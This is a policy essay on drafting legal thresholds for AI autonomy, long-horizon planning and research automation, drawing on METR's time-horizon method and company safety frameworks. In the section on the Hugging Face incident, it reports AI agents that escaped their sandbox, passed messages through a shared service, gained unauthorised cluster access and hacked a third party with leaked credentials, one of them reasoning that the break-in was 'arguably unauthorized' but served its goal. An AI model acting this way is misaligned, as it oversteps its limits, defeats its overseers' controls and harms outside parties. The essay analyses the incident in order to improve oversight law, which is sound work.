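Outside readers mostly took the same side. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the framework, had listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Nolan. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher names two other analysts who agreed and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute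 before a model ships.

### A condition that nobody could test

Even OpenAI's reading required someone to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company admitted in the model's system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" the capability on these tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

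The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI described the model's results in simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks, and that it often gave up or asked for hints even when told not to.

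With evidence like this, the result depends on whether the developer assumes that an unproven capability is present or absent, and OpenAI did both. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence that the model possessed it. If it had applied the cybersecurity rule to autonomy as well, the safeguards would have been required even on its own reading of the clause.

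The two capabilities also overlap more than the dispute suggested. One way to reach High is to automate a cyber operation from end to end against a reasonably hardened target. A model that can do this can probably carry out a long sequence of actions amounting to a cyberattack without human direction, which is nearly OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this kind of automation, so it seems it could not rule out long-range autonomy either. The other way to reach High is to automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which needs less independence. Under a framework that depended on this difference, OpenAI should have recorded which way the model qualified.

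California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced no action over this release by early December. In February his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

There might also have been a dispute about which document was binding. In its undated Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI designates that document as its framework under SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go further than the law requires. If the designation already applied in February, breaking the Preparedness Framework did not automatically breach SB 53, although the state could still have claimed that OpenAI made misleading statements. Anthropic made a similar split shortly before SB 53 took effect when, according to Gallagher, it published a thinner compliance document that has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

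### The Hugging Face incident

Five months later, OpenAI's models demonstrated unaided work much more clearly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) begins with an internal test of hacking skill, for which the company reduced the models' safeguards and put each agent in an isolated environment. Most of the harmful activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

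The agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and then a way to reach the internet. Many were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." The effort was also unnecessary for many agents, which already had the answers they needed but wrongly assumed that the grader would require more.

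OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May one internal team had seen agents using the message service and getting onto the internet. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of that service in July did not understand what the agents had been doing.

A definition of a dangerous capability should ignore what the developer has allowed. The agents had almost no permission, and a scale based on the user's role might rank an isolated agent working on a test quite low. Yet these agents worked for days without human direction, obtained other people's credentials and computing power, and escaped their controls.

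OpenAI thinks the agents achieved much more by pooling their discoveries than any one of them might have alone. A test of a single copy of a model on a single task would not measure this, so a clause on unaided work should cover "one or more copies of the model, working together or separately".

The incident weakens OpenAI's position from then on, but it doesn't prove that the company was wrong in February, because these were different and stronger models. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that the model behind the hack plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked where its safeguards were.

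### Whether the models were "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called "Critical". If a model reaches it in cybersecurity, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal.

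*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had met the threshold. Johnston said that "a plain reading" of the threshold supported this, but he also saw a possible defence for OpenAI. The flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kinds, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core, so the models might not have shown exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said that it was conducting a review.

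Johnston's doubt affects only the first way of qualifying. Under the second, the agents had less than a high-level goal of attacking Hugging Face, since nobody had asked them to attack it. The uncertain words are "novel" and "hardened". Hugging Face might count as hardened because it is a professionally run company that holds other people's data, but the framework doesn't define the term, and a lawyer for OpenAI could point out that some of the passwords were already public. The second description fits the incident fairly well, but a court wouldn't be bound to accept it, and a promise to stop development should not depend on an undefined word like "hardened".

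On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that another model, its forthcoming Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter security.

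Whether this honoured the promise to halt depends on the words "may" and "specified". "May" would have been enough to require a halt if OpenAI had followed its February practice of treating a model as over the threshold when it couldn't rule that out. And the framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" suitable safeguards, which it can do by writing them down. A drafter who wants the safeguards working before development resumes should write "implemented and tested".

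### Defining what a model did

California's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because SB 53 requires death or injury. OpenAI's August proposal covers conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This definition is conduct-based because it describes what a model does, rather than what it can do, as a capability-based definition would.

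The proposed wording covers the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It probably doesn't cover the agents' first unauthorised access to the internet that May, or the administrator access they gained to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters in July, because neither necessarily involved a third party's security. A regulator would most want to hear about these two events, since they came before the harm or showed that the developer had lost control of its own systems. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls, but proposed this as a security measure. A reporting duty could cover all three incidents if it applied to any bypass of a control "that the developer or a third party uses to restrict access".

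That wording needs a lower limit, because agents try to get past access restrictions all the time, and a law that made every blocked attempt reportable would overwhelm the regulator with notices. The law could exclude failed attempts, and successful ones that give the agent no access beyond its own test.

Conduct is easier to prove than ability, but a duty based on conduct starts only after the model has acted and someone has noticed. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report than one that monitors them well. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to monitor for such conduct.

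Counting incidents can be contentious too. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after the events of the summer (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents.

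Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither claim requires a court to decide whether a model was "autonomous", which may be an advantage for the state. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

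A statute can define autonomy by both capability and conduct, and treat conduct as evidence of capability. If a model has broken out of a test environment, the law could treat it as able to do so from then on, regardless of its test scores. But if a model has never escaped, that does not show it cannot, because it may never have tried.

### Writing the clause

A drafter can avoid most of the February dispute by stating which sense of autonomy is meant and putting every condition in the sentence that creates the duty. "Highly autonomous" could become "able to complete the listed kinds of work without human help, whether or not anyone permits it to do so". If a safeguard is needed only when two capabilities occur together, the clause should read "if a model has both", rather than leaving the second capability to an explanatory column or a later safety report.

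The clause should also name the test, or the body that will choose it, and specify how models are treated while no good test exists. That default can matter more than the definition. Suppose 20 models are rated High in cybersecurity and four of them have long-range autonomy. The available proxy tests identify two of the four and clear eight of the other 16, but are inconclusive for the remaining ten. If the law presumes that those ten have the capability, 12 models need the safeguards, eight of them unnecessarily. If it presumes that they lack it, two models with long-range autonomy go without the safeguards.

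The first default, presuming the capability, looks better for a duty such as monitoring. In August OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which is a heavy but bearable burden for eight harmless models. For a ban on release, the same default would keep those eight models off the market, and a legislature might reasonably prefer a temporary licence with conditions. Presuming the capability also gives developers a reason to build the missing test, since a reliable one would free the eight models from the duty.

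## Measuring long-horizon ability by task length

Long-horizon planning is easier to test than autonomy because evaluators have a published method for measuring something close to it, with results for models going back to 2019. The EU's Code of Practice does not define long-horizon planning. A drafter who wants to define it will probably turn to METR's time horizon, the length of task that METR predicts a model will complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

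Suppose a statute covers any model with "a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more". A judge could apply this threshold as easily as a speed limit if two competent evaluators would get the same number and finishing long tasks is a good sign of the danger the legislature wants to prevent.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR expanded the suite to 228 in January 2026. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as a question about programming language syntax, take a programmer a few seconds. One of the hardest is fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot, which takes about 30 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Each task has complete instructions and an automatic scoring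 method.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to finish the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It did so for 29% of the tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis from Berkeley.

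The AI model then tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a curve to these results that gives the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a human time *t*:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

METR chooses the two numbers *h* and β to match each model's results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula can be written without σ:

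*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

For *p* to be 0.8, (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup> has to equal 1/4. The 80% time horizon is therefore *h*(1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newer models have since overtaken it, but METR has documented its estimate of the model's time horizon unusually well. A METR research note from March 2026 gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the note's table of adjusted results implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

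The 50% horizon is about 10.3 times the 80% horizon, so β = log 4 / log 10.3, or about 0.6. For an eight-hour task, (8/12)<sup>0.6</sup> is about 0.78, and the predicted success rate is 1/1.78, or 56%.

Because β is so small, success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The same curve predicts 33% success on a 40-hour task and 17% on a 160-hour one, although METR had no tasks that long to check it against. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks would heavily affect the results.

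If a drafter writes "time horizon" without specifying a success rate, the threshold could be read as anything from seconds to half a day. A court also cannot use a fixed multiplier to convert a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons in the original paper, but the ratio is about a tenth for Opus 4.6.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all had the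 same result, but that figure would be about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve.

A hospital that wants to use an agent needs it to be reliable, so the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is more relevant than the 50% figure. For a dangerous capability, even a 50% threshold may be too strict, because an attacker can choose the kinds of task on which the model always succeeds and ignore the rest.

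### An eight-hour threshold applied to one model

METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which meets the eight-hour threshold. But the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

The interval is wide because few tasks are hard enough to show where the model begins to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours.

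Even with the same tasks and attempts, the result depends on the method of analysis. METR tried several reasonable alternative methods in its March note, and the table below applies the eight-hour threshold to their results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Covered at eight hours? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's method before a correction on 3 March | About 14 h 30 min | Yes |
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
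| Same slope β for every model | About 8 h 20 min | Barely |
| Curve 35% below the main estimate | About 7 h 50 min | No |
| Corrected method, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | No |

The correction on 3 March removed a term that had made METR's fitted curves slightly too shallow. Any evaluator might make this kind of mistake, and correcting it lowered the estimate by about two and a half hours.

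The shape of the curve causes a harder problem, because the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a strong model occasionally fails one, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

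That is a bad property for a legal measure, because a model could fall below the threshold by getting better at easy tasks. Moving the threshold to the 80% horizon doesn't help much. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, but raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

One fix is to give every model the same slope. In METR's comparison, this version best predicted results on task groups left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat the original method on all but one of their 12 accuracy measures. A drafter choosing a curve today would have good reason to prefer this one to METR's main method, even though it puts Opus 4.6 only about 20 minutes above the threshold.

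The private-task result has a different cause. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by at most 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If they are, the lower figure leaves out something the model can do. A regulator might still prefer private tasks, because it can't easily check every developer's claim that it didn't train on the public ones.

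METR's researcher was least sure about the noise in the human times. By the note's estimate, 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the data, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that frontier models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

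Most of these changes lower the estimate, but at least one raises it. METR's human completion times leave out failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is consistent with a horizon of seven hours or fifteen, which are on either side of an eight-hour threshold.

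Updating the suite can also change a model's legal status. When METR replaced its original suite with the present one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If a law had set the threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt when OpenAI released it in August 2025 and covered the following January, without any change to the model. At the same time as it replaced the suite, METR changed the software that runs the tests. It attributes only a small share of the differences to the new software, but a statute should still name both the tasks and the software.

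### Models beyond the end of the suite

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Mythos was the last model METR added before it revised the task suite.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. Lee points out that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing four people on each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $960,000 in wages. A government or any frontier developer could afford that. Finding the people is harder, since an experienced programmer might have to leave a job to spend a month on a test. Models would also keep improving in the meantime. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a set of longer programming tasks called MirrorCode, and models could already do some of them before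 the set was finished.

The same proportional increase in task length might also reflect different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian used the AI results to estimate how hard each task is for a model, and compared that with the time humans take. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

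Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours. If there is one between 40 and 160 hours, a law that puts light duties on models at 40 hours and heavy duties on models at 160 would separate models with nearly the same ability. METR's formula assumes a straight line, so its fit wouldn't reveal a flat stretch.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information,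 reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

At that rate, an eight-hour threshold is already too low to distinguish between frontier models. A legislature that wants to identify the most capable models of 2027 would need a threshold of perhaps 100 or 200 hours. At that length, evaluators have the fewest tasks and rely most on estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

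### What the number leaves out

The time horizon test scores the finished work, so it doesn't measure planning directly. A model can succeed by careful planning, by trial and error, or because it has seen something similar before. METR does exclude work that anyone could split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on remembering what has already failed. Success on such tasks is good evidence that a model can manage dependent steps. It is weaker evidence that the model can choose a distant goal or prepare for an opponent's response, which "strategising" in the Code of Practice seems to include.

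The time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can keep acting. METR describes it as a measure of difficulty, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in one or two hours. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of superintelligence refers to operating autonomously for "long periods", and the top tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to working alone for "extended periods". A lawyer who used a time horizon to prove that a model met either description would be confusing human working time with the model's running time. Drafters can prevent this by writing "tasks that take a human expert eight hours" instead of "eight-hour tasks".

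A time horizon measured in one field does not carry over to others. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but were at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, how long a task takes a human is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to measure video understanding, which found little correlation between human time and AI success, and a 2026 study that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economic tasks. A statute that specifies "a 50% time horizon of eight hours" without naming a field could cover a model because of its programming ability even if the legislature was worried about fraud or biology.

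METR's tasks leave out messy work, which is their most serious omission for predicting what models will do in an ordinary job. The tasks are self-contained and have a clear definition of success. The human testers also start with no knowledge of the project, so eight hours of their time is more like a new contractor's day than an experienced employee's. In the original paper, models did much worse on messier tasks. In later METR work, they also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

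New evidence from November supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Newsroom America reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate test in which Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its general capability index.

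Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style 80% horizons with data on how well models do real work inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. However, Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from Epoch's index, and METR didn't measure them directly, so the multiples could shrink or grow once someone tests the same models both ways. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which supports the direction of Naam's finding.

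This criticism is stronger against forecasts about jobs than against a safety law. Breaking into a computer network is close to what METR's suite measures, because the work is technical and the attacker knows at once whether the attempt succeeded. Running a fraud for months is less like the suite's tasks, since it involves other people and success is hard to judge along the way. A drafter should therefore start from the threat the law is meant to address. A horizon based on software and security tasks is a reasonably close measure of the danger from cyberattacks, but it could be far too high or too low for a model that manipulates an organisation over a year.

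### Tests that run for a long time

Some evaluators give a model one long job instead of many separate tasks. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced Vending-Bench in 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2, and its score is the value of its cash and stock at the end. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep track of orders and money across a full run that can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than it can process at once.

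Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the one human who tried. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. All the models had runs that went wrong, often because the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up. Today's models would score much higher, but the test still shows a kind of failure that separate tasks can miss.

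Vending-Bench measures sustained activity more directly than a time horizon does, so it fits a phrase like "operates for long periods" better. As a legal indicator, though, it has its own problems. There is no obvious amount of money at which a shopkeeping agent becomes dangerous, and the score depends on details of the simulation, such as how customers respond to prices. Results also vary so much between runs that the statute would have to specify whether the average, the best or the worst one counts. For a dangerous capability, the best run is usually the relevant one, because someone who wants to misuse a model can start again after a failure.

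MirrorCode is closer to a long project. Epoch reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without human help, work that Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. That is well beyond the model's 12-hour horizon, which shows how much the type of task matters. When a model copies an existing program, that program defines exactly what the finished work should do, and few month-long projects begin with such complete instructions.

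A regulator could reasonably use all three kinds of test. Separate tasks of known length allow comparisons between models, a simulated business tests whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal, and a long project tests whether the extrapolation from shorter tasks holds. If the results conflict, the regulator has a reason to investigate further before imposing a heavy legal duty.

### A steady trend and an uncertain level

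METR's best defence of its measure is that the rate of progress is much more certain than the horizon of any one model. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, estimates for individual models moved by as much as 57%, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this. The doubling time moved by less than 10% across every variation, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as people differ from one another.

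The difference arises because, if every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon also doubles but the rate of growth stays the same.

The trend isn't quite as solid as the matching 196-day figures suggest. METR hadn't retested the three earliest models, so it used their old estimates in both calculations. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 with the new suite. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the trend. Nobody outside METR can yet test whether this happened.

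A forecaster can tolerate a large error in the level of the trend. If the level is off by a factor of 2.3, which is about 1.2 doublings, a forecast of when models will be able to do a month of work is off by roughly five months, at 131 days per doubling. The same error matters more in law, because a legal duty applies to a single model rather than to the whole series of models from several companies that the trend describes. The error could change whether the law covers a model that a developer wants to release next week.

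A legislature can still use the trend to decide how often to review a threshold. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, so a threshold set at the frontier when a bill passes will be well below it within months. This is a good reason to review the threshold at least once a year, or to let a regulator change it.

A comparison with a named model is probably a safer threshold than a number of hours. The clause could cover any model that does at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same long tasks, with the same software and the same number of attempts. Errors in human times would then matter much less, because the evaluator wouldn't have to convert the results into hours or decide whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours or 15. One unusual task could still change the result in a close case. Nguyen and Fithian's work gives some support for this approach. They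 estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use human hours, and after rescaling, their estimates reproduced METR's chart almost exactly.

A threshold defined by a reference model is harder for the public to understand than one defined by task length. Legislators have some idea what "eight hours of expert work" means, but "as capable as Opus 4.6" means little to anyone who hasn't used that model. Old models also become unavailable, which is one reason METR retested only 14 of 33 models on its new suite. The statute would therefore have to require the reference model's developer to keep a working copy for the regulator, or allow the regulator to name a replacement after testing both models side by side.

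If a legislature prefers a threshold in hours, the clause has to specify the version of the task suite, the field, the success rate, the curve and the software. It also has to specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. Depending on that choice alone, the figure for Opus 4.6 can be as low as 5 hours or as high as 66.

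## Wording a definition of AI research automation

Many of METR's tasks resemble the technical work of AI research, so a drafter could also define AI research automation by task length. Anthropic once used a similar definition. Such task-based definitions cover a system that can complete specified research tasks. Companies have also written job-based definitions, which cover a system that can do a researcher's job, and outcome-based definitions, which apply once AI progress speeds up.

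Lawmakers have offered little wording to copy, because the EU's Code of Practice and the Sanders–Casar bill name AI research automation but set no measurable level for it.

Any definition has to specify what counts as AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A definition that requires AI to automate only the design and running of experiments could apply while people still choose every idea, but one that requires it to automate all four tasks would apply only when people had hardly anything left to do.

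The table shows the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which a higher number means protection against stronger attackers.

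| Threshold | Wording | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost | Planned safeguards, including logs of all critical AI development and outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly because of automation | The same |
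| OpenAI, High | Impact equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024 | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | "a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up "sustainably for several months" | The same |
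| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3 recommended |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Able to automate fully "the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4 recommended for the whole field |

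None of these thresholds is task-based.

### Completing set tasks

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a checkpoint for models that could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" by themselves, where the hours are how long an expert would take. Anthropic considered falling short of this checkpoint enough to rule out both of its thresholds for AI research. If a model reached it, the company would aim to have stronger security nearly in place, publish an update and start testing for the full thresholds.

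A task test is useful here as an early warning. A model has to be able to do an afternoon's programming before it can replace a researcher, but a model that passes may still be bad at choosing experiments. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the test.

The checkpoint stops being useful once models pass it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of roughly 12 hours, so a test using two- to eight-hour tasks probably couldn't rule anything out, and Anthropic had to answer the harder question directly.

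Writing the tasks into the policy caused a smaller problem. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that the company had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its first policy with better ones. That policy was ambiguous about whether the company had to amend the text first. A developer bound by a statute could be penalized for making the same improvement.

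Task tests also cover only part of AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and do little to test how well a model generates and prioritises ideas. A task-based definition could therefore apply too early to a model that only writes code, and too late to one that contributes mostly by choosing better experiments.

Longer tasks would help with this. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay criticising OpenAI's Critical threshold, proposes halting development when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference will accept. This threshold is much more concrete than OpenAI's, but two months is more than 300 working hours. Evaluators have few tasks that long, and the human completion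 times for them are mostly estimates. The measurement would therefore be uncertain, which is a weakness in a rule with consequences as serious as halting development.

### Doing a researcher's job

The 2025 policy's lower research threshold, called AI R&D-4, covered any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to protect the model better against theft and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

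A job-based definition covers the parts of research that nobody has written a test for, such as noticing that a result looks wrong. It is also easy for a judge to understand. But it is hard to prove whether a model has reached the threshold.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The uncertainty mattered relatively little because the company had already applied the required security standard to its strongest models since May 2025. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which did much of what the written case would have done. A drafter can copy this approach by applying a mild duty whenever a developer can't confidently rule out the capability.

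Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave the example of biology, where models passed most of the quick tests but slower studies gave unclear results. The new policy had no threshold for AI that could replace a single entry-level researcher, and critics could argue from the timing that companies move thresholds when models reach them.

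Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed this part of the report, with access to some non-public material, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

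METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Any definition that requires a model to "fully automate" a job has the same serious weakness. If AI did 80% of every researcher's work and people spent all their time on the other 20%, research output could rise as much as fivefold, even though the AI hadn't fully automated any job.

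The job can also change while the definition stays the same. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift people towards checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. If entry-level researchers in 2027 mainly supervise agents, a model that can do everything their predecessors did in 2024 might be unable to do their job. Anthropic's wording had no date, so it was unclear which version of the job counted.

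OpenAI's High threshold avoids much of this. It has a 2024 baseline and measures how much a model helps existing researchers, so a model can reach it without replacing anyone. But to apply it, someone has to estimate what those researchers would have achieved without the model and decide how much a "highly performant" engineer would have added.

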